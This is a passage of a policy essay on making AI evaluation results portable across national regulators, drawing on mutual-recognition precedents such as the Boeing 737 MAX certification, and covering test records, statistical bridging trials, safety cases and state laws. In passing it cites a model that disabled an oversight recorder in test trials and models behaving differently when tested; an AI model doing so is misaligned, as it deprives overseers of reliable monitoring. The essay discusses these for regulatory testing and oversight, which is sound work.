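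Unlike the failed medical device annex of 1998, the programme gives the participating regulators a shared method and lets them assess the auditing companies together. The regulators observe audits and grade problems on a common scale, and auditors must report the most serious findings within five working days. The EU takes part only as an observer, so the programme hasn't solved the problem the annex was supposed to solve.

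### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely heavily on the authority in the country where an aircraft was designed. For a Boeing aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines selected features and accepts the findings of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the rest. The FAA certified the first version of the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA approved it the same month.

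The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. New flight control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. An international review later found that Boeing had described the software in fragments and that the FAA didn't fully understand it. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about how the software worked.

Many foreign approvals rested partly on this review, so they added less evidence than the same number of independent reviews would have. If each review has a 10% chance of missing a flaw in an aircraft, two independent reviews have a 1% chance of both missing it. If the second authority accepts the first review instead of doing its own, the chance stays at 10%.

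Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash, and EASA followed on March 12. The FAA initially said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded it on March 13. Authorities that normally relied on the FAA's judgment could therefore stop doing so within days.

Restoring that trust took much longer. EASA refused to delegate approval of Boeing's changes to the FAA and did its own design review. It examined the wider flight control system as well as MCAS, looked at how crews would respond to failures, and ran its own test flights. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later. EASA, unlike the FAA, let pilots disable a distracting false stall warning. It also temporarily barred the aircraft from certain high-precision landings.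 Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

The case shows the value of keeping enough expertise to take over a review. A country without its own flight control specialists could have grounded the aircraft, but it would have had to wait for another authority to decide whether the repairs were safe.

### When recognition lasts

Lessons about mutual recognition come from a few well-documented cases, mostly involving the United States and Europe. More than 130 agreements exist worldwide, but Correia de Brito and colleagues found that governments rarely report how the agreements work in practice. Several conditions recur in the documented cases, but there are too few cases to tell how much each condition matters.

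Shared standards seem to help a great deal. In 2004, the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's approvals of marine equipment. This was relatively easy because both already followed International Maritime Organisation rules. That year, the European Commission concluded that recognition agreements without shared standards were no longer worth negotiating. The later success with drug inspections suggests this was too pessimistic, since regulators can agree on what an inspection must achieve without following identical procedures.

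Regulators also need a reason and the legal power to take part. Trade officials and business leaders drove the 1998 agreement, but OSHA and the FDA had to carry it out and would have taken much of the blame for an unsafe product. The FDA's position changed when it gained new legal powers and could use the inspection time it saved on riskier factories. OSHA could not expect a comparable gain.

Countries have also gone further in recognizing each other's evidence than each other's final decisions. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a coalition of American and European consumer groups, argues that governments should never extend recognition to product approval, because that would hand their authority to foreign regulators or private companies. Aviation shows that regulators can rely partly on a foreign approval, but also that doing so can lead to serious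 harm when the original review is wrong.

The consumer groups also feared that agreements would make it harder to raise safety standards, because each side would be tied to the other's rules. The boat annex suggests that tightening rules can instead stop an agreement from working. The EU tightened its rules on noise and emissions despite the annex, which then stopped operating.

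## What would make AI evaluation results portable

Governments have agreements that let them rely on each other's chemical tests and factory inspections, but they have no equivalent for AI evaluations. To create one, they would first have to decide which of these to accept from each other: the raw test records, the finding, the evaluator's accreditation, and the determination that the risk is acceptable.

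### Four things that could cross a border

| What crosses | What authorities must share first | How feasible it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records, such as prompts, outputs and tool logs | A secure channel, the developer's permission and a readable log format | Technically easy, but secrecy often prevents it |
| A finding, such as "0 successes in 50 trials" | Definitions of the task, the model version and a success | Feasible for simple automated tests, harder for agents |
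| An evaluator's accreditation | Criteria for competence and independence, and a way to check them | Proposals for criteria exist, but governments have not adopted common ones |
| A determination that the risk is acceptable | A threshold, baseline, burden of proof and safety margin | Unrealistic for severe risks |

Raw records require the least trust, because the authority that receives them can redo the analysis. Suppose the original testers counted an attack as a success only if the model copied a secret file. An authority that worries about any break-in could use the logs to count the attempts that got inside the network but never reached the file. It couldn't do that if it had only the figure "0 of 50". Many evaluators already use common software, such as the UK institute's Inspect, so they can usually read each other's logs. Sharing the logs is harder, because they can contain attack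 instructions or a company's trade secrets.

A regulator can rely on another country's alarming findings more easily than its reassuring ones. If a model breaks into a test network once in Britain, a Korean regulator knows that version can do it, no matter how hard the British testers tried. If the model never breaks in, the result means little unless the testers describe how hard they tried.

Because models can behave differently when they are being tested, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE that ends in a "restricted claim" instead of a score. For the model with the recorder, such a claim might read: "This version disabled the recorder in 3 of 50 artificial trials. These trials do not establish how often it would do so in ordinary use." A regulator anywhere could use that claim without being misled.

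Accreditation would spare authorities from examining every test in detail. Some of the criteria could come from AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations. It calls on AI companies to use evaluators that they don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment tied to the findings. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. These conditions mostly concern independence, so an evaluator could meet them all and still be bad at drawing out a model's abilities.

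Accepting a determination is a much bigger step for a government, because it also means accepting another country's judgement about how much danger is tolerable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one ambitious version, in which an international agency would certify national regimes and countries without a certified regime couldn't import the most advanced chips. That would give governments a strong reason to take part, but they would first have to agree on what a safe regime is. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

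### Carrying a clean result into a stricter regime

Suppose British testers give a model 50 attack tasks, and it completes none. A regulator abroad admits a model only if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on such tasks is below 5%. With no successes in 50 trials, the upper bound is about 5.8%, so the result narrowly misses the regulator's threshold.

The regulator can't tell how to close the gap until it knows what the British testers did. At a minimum, the file would need these items:

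| Item | What it records | What else could explain "0 of 50" |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, who ran it and on what date | The provider ran a weakened copy |
| Safeguards | Which refusals, filters and monitors were on | The filters stopped a capable model |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, reasoning effort, tries per task, and settings the testers discarded | The testers didn't try hard enough |
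| Access | What the testers could see and change, and for how long | The testers had too little time or information |
| Grading | The rule for success, the grader's version and any human checks | The grader missed successes |
| Raw logs | Every prompt, output and tool action, plus the grader's own logs | A tool crashed in every trial |

The file should also list every batch of trials, because a tester who ran five batches could have sent only the best one.

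If everything is in order, nine more clean trials would be enough, because 59 in total bring the upper bound just under 5%. Running them is the AI equivalent of a bridging study and takes much less work than starting again.

The nine trials have to use the same version, safeguards, elicitation and grader as the first 50. They also need fresh tasks from the same pool, ones the testers have not used to improve their prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a rule of thumb that evaluators keep 20–30% of their tasks for the final test and use most of the rest for tuning. At that rate, testers would need roughly 200 to 300 tasks to have 59 left for the final test.

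The regulator should also decide in advance what to do if one of the nine attempts succeeds. Even a model with a true rate of 1% would succeed at least once in nine tries about 9% of the time. One success in 93 trials would also show a rate below 5%, so the developer might ask to run 34 more trials. But if the regulator agrees only after seeing the success, a model with a true rate of 5% has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 4.8% to about 7.5%.

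Nine trials are not enough if the model has changed. The original 50 trials tested the old version, and nine trials in which the new one never succeeds show only that its success rate is probably below 28%. The regulator needs 59 new trials unless the developer can show that the update made no relevant difference.

A change of language creates the same problem. Suppose the tasks are harmful requests instead, the original 50 were in English, and the nine new ones are in Japanese. The model complies with 0.5% of them in English but 20% in Japanese, where its safeguards are weaker. All 59 trials would still be clean about 10% of the time, and the regulator would then approve a model whose failure rate in Japanese is four times the limit. If all 59 requests were in Japanese, the chance of a clean run would be about 1 in 500,000.

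Deployment can differ even when the model and the language are the same. People use models through applications that add instructions, tools and data, so the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing the whole system. If the British trials used a model without internet access, they reveal little about a product that can browse the web and log in to company accounts.

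Even an unchanged version name doesn't guarantee that evaluators are testing the same system. According to the network's guidance, providers can run the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, such as by compressing it or limiting how much text it can take in. The network advises evaluators to compare a few early results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. To give a clear result, this check needs some easier tasks. If the model solved about half of them in Britain and almost none abroad, something other than its hacking ability has probably changed.

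### What the institutes have agreed to record

The network completed this guidance, its first, for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the members hope the guidance will make evaluations easier to compare. Evaluators who follow it would produce much of the file in the worked example. They would keep full logs, record the model version and the exact test code, say whether safeguards were on, and document each change to their prompts.

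However, the guidance covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special difficulties of testing agents. The recorder test and most hacking tests are therefore largely outside its scope. For uplift studies, it refers readers to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, which covers each stage of a study from design to documentation. UK AISI expects the network to work on agents next.

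The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, where regimes differ most. It recommends that evaluators grade answers the same way whenever they compare models, but lets them vary prompts and settings if they want to measure each model's best performance.

A standard report would at least make it easy to see how two tests differed. In an earlier post, UK AISI wrote that network members saw templates as an effective way to make tests transparent, but could not agree on how flexible they should be. A rigid template makes it easier to compare two hacking tests but may have no place for what matters in a persuasion study. A sensible compromise would be a short compulsory section with the items in the file above, followed by a free-form section.

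*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators also disclose their relationship with the developer and almost always give a confidence interval. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right isn't clearly better. Regulators who receive only the two scores might treat them as a ranking.

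None of this obliges an authority to accept a result. The network's members also have their own interests in what becomes standard. In February, CAISI (2026) promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for high-quality measurement in the network. China isn't a member, so a result from a Chinese question bank wouldn't have even these shared practices to support it.

Two institutions could go further than all ten members together. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the EU's AI Office and the UK institute might divide their work. It proposes mutual recognition of evaluation results, consistent ways to accredit those who develop evaluations, and regular meetings to interpret findings, with a memorandum of understanding as a starting point. The two bodies seem to complement each other. By early 2025, the UK institute, which can't enforce anything,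 had tested 16 models, while the AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers but had not yet run a technical evaluation.

Under the proposal from Thurnherr and colleagues, each side could keep the most sensitive tests to itself and set risk thresholds to suit its own priorities. Such cooperation would therefore probably stop at accepting each other's data, and each side would still make its own determinations.

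### Shared frameworks, safety cases and registries

Developers' safety frameworks are hard to compare because each company defines danger differently. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a template that any developer could adapt to meet the EU Code of Practice. One of its tiers for cyber offence begins when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. An outside tester could check whether a model has reached that threshold, which many company frameworks don't make possible for their own thresholds.

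But a common template doesn't make the limits equal. If the 50 British tasks were eight-hour challenges and the elicitation was strong, 0 successes would easily show that the model is below METR's tier. Five straight failures would be enough, since a model with a 50% success rate would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, but the regulator with the 5% limit needs 59. Similarly, the template's tier for chemical and biological weapons starts at more than 100 deaths, while California counts incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

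For biological risk, the template comes close to reusing developers' determinations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each treated one of their models as possibly dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The template presumes that any model with similar scores on the relevant benchmarks has reached the same tier, unless better evidence shows otherwise. This seems a good way to reuse a determination, because it extends only precautions to other models and doesn't let a developer declare a model safe.

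A company would have to fill gaps in the template. METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank and warns that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient.

Safety cases could give foreign regulators more of the reasoning behind an evaluation result. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates that separate the claim, the evidence and the argument that connects them. In the worked example, the evidence is 59 clean trials, and the claim is that attackers will succeed less than 5% of the time. The argument is that the test tasks resemble real attacks and that the testers tried as hard as real attackers would. A foreign regulator could accept the trials but reject the argument, perhaps because it expects attackers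 with bigger budgets, and then ask for stronger elicitation.

Lee and colleagues also propose a validator and a registry. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would use the validator to check that a safety case is complete and that its evidence is authentic. The registry would store verified cases so that agencies could compare systems and trace changes. It could also hold restricted claims like those Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, each tied to a model version and a protocol.

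Readers of a registry could mistake "verified" for "safe". A validator might confirm that 50 trials took place and that the report describes them accurately, but a busy official abroad might read the entry as approval. Each entry should therefore state what the validator checked and when the claim expires. Expiry matters because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many applications run on another company's model, which may change without the application's owner knowing.

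### Laws that accept another authority's rules

A few AI laws already let a developer satisfy one authority by following another's rules, though mostly for incident reports. Under California's law, a developer can declare that it will follow a federal rule instead of the state's once the Office of Emergency Services has designated the federal rule as equivalent or stricter (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). This applies even if the federal rule doesn't require a report to the state.

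California keeps some control. A developer that breaks the federal rule after making the declaration also breaks California law, and the office must cancel the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent. An agreement on foreign test results could work the same way: a developer could rely on a foreign testing standard, but would answer to the local regulator if it didn't meet that standard.

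New York's version is similar, but a developer that chooses the federal route must send the state copies of its federal reports, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under Illinois's law, a federal regime could also substitute for the state's rules on reducing catastrophic risk and on independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the federal rules would have to include audits at least as rigorous as the state's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

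All three clauses depend on a suitable federal rule, and none covers foreign law. A different Illinois bill came closer to international recognition. It would have treated a developer with a suitable safety protocol as complying with one of the bill's duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. But the bill would have accepted only a promise to follow European rules, not a European test result. The law that Illinois enacted recognises only federal standards.

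Europe's rules for general-purpose models are no more open to foreign results. The EU Code of Practice lets a developer cite reports it has already sent to the AI Office, which reduces repetition only within that authority. A developer could still submit British or American test results as evidence, and the AI Office would judge them like any other evidence.

The AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, provides for foreign certifiers. Under *Article 39*, a certifier from another country can do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with that country and the certifier meets equivalent requirements. *Recital 127* encourages the European Commission to pursue such agreements. The certifier would apply EU rules, much as under the EU's 1998 agreement with the United States, so neither side would have to accept the other's view of acceptable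 risk. Article 39 doesn't cover evaluators of general-purpose models, but lawmakers could extend this approach to them.

Format is the easiest thing to share. California accepts a system card as a transparency report, so a developer could write one document for several audiences and include the same table of results in its California and EU filings, even though officials in each place would use it to answer different questions.

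### What governments would gain

The most obvious benefit of portable results is less duplicate testing. If five authorities each tested a new model for 20 business days, they would use 100 days of evaluators' time. If one did the full test and the other four each spent three days on bridging checks, they would use 32. The evaluators could spend the other 68 days on risks nobody had tested.

Portability matters because skilled evaluators are scarce. UK AISI reports that the French institute's contribution to the Seoul meeting was a guide to setting priorities when time, computing power and expertise are limited. A small country may have no realistic alternative to foreign tests, and refusing them would probably leave it with none.

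Pooled records can also support stronger conclusions than separate tests can. Suppose ten institutes each run 50 trials with the same protocol and model version, and none records a success. Each institute alone can show only that the success rate is below about 5.8%. If they pool their records, the 500 trials lower that bound to 0.6%. Ten public statements of "no successes" would not justify the lower bound, because readers couldn't tell whether the institutes had run the same test or reused the same tasks.

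Comparable evidence also makes disputes easier to resolve. During the Fable 5 suspension, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic and the US government disagreed about what the bypass did or about how much risk to accept. With a common evidence file, the two sides could have settled the facts and argued only about acceptable risk.

### Objections to portability

Some of the most important tests are secret. A government that uses classified knowledge of weapons to test a model can't send the tasks abroad. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposes sharing different levels of detail with the public, with trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes, and with the developer. For dangerous tasks, evaluators could describe how they built and checked the test, and perhaps include harmless invented examples.

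If a trusted institute warns that a model gave real help with a weapon, another government can act first and ask for details later, even if the test tasks are secret. A clean result from secret tasks is less useful abroad, because nobody there can judge whether the tasks were hard enough. Authorities should probably treat such a result as weak evidence and run their own tests where they can.

Sharing test items also makes them more likely to leak, and a model that has trained on the questions may score well without having the ability. The Canadian post recommends holding back a large share of each test set, though evaluators still disagree about how much. The private questions can then reveal a leak, because a model that scores 90% on the shared questions and 60% on equally difficult private ones has probably seen the shared ones. Instead of sharing questions, authorities could also give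 the institute that owns them access to the model and ask it to run the test.

Models may change faster than authorities can exchange files. If a developer updates its model every month and a foreign authority takes two months to accept a result, each accepted result will apply to a version that customers no longer use. A quick recheck reliably detects only large changes. Fourteen trials of the new version without a success would rule out a success rate above about 20%, but could easily miss a rise from 1% to 6%. Authorities could accept a quick recheck for minor updates and require the full number of trials after retraining, new tools or weaker safeguards. The developer would have to disclose these changes, since outsiders often can't see them.

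Portability could also reward weak testing. Suppose a good evaluator finds a dangerous capability in 90% of the models that have it, and a poor one finds it in 40%. If every country accepts results from either, a developer can choose the poor one, and 60% of the dangerous models it tests will enter every market with a clean result. Rules on independence wouldn't prevent this, because the poor evaluator may be honest.

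Several measures would make it harder for developers to choose evaluators for their favorable results. Authorities could require developers to name every evaluator they hired, including those whose results they didn't use. A clean result from one country should not cancel an alarming one from another unless someone explains the difference. Authorities could also test evaluators by giving each of them the same model with a deliberately hidden capability and suspending those that repeatedly fail to find it. These safeguards would take money and staff, which would reduce the savings from portability.

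The most serious objection to portability is that duplication sometimes catches mistakes. Foreign regulators that relied on the American review of the Boeing 737 MAX inherited its errors, and the same could happen with a flawed AI test. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to use several evaluators for this reason, and to let them publish where their conclusions differ. Thurnherr and colleagues generally favour cooperation, but they also see value in interpreting results more than once when the methods are uncertain.

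But a second authority that repeats a test with the same tools isn't checking the result independently. If the first test missed a danger because the tools were too weak, the second probably will too. The second authority would learn more by reading the first authority's logs and spending its own 20 days on something the first didn't try, such as fine-tuning the model or attacking it in another language.
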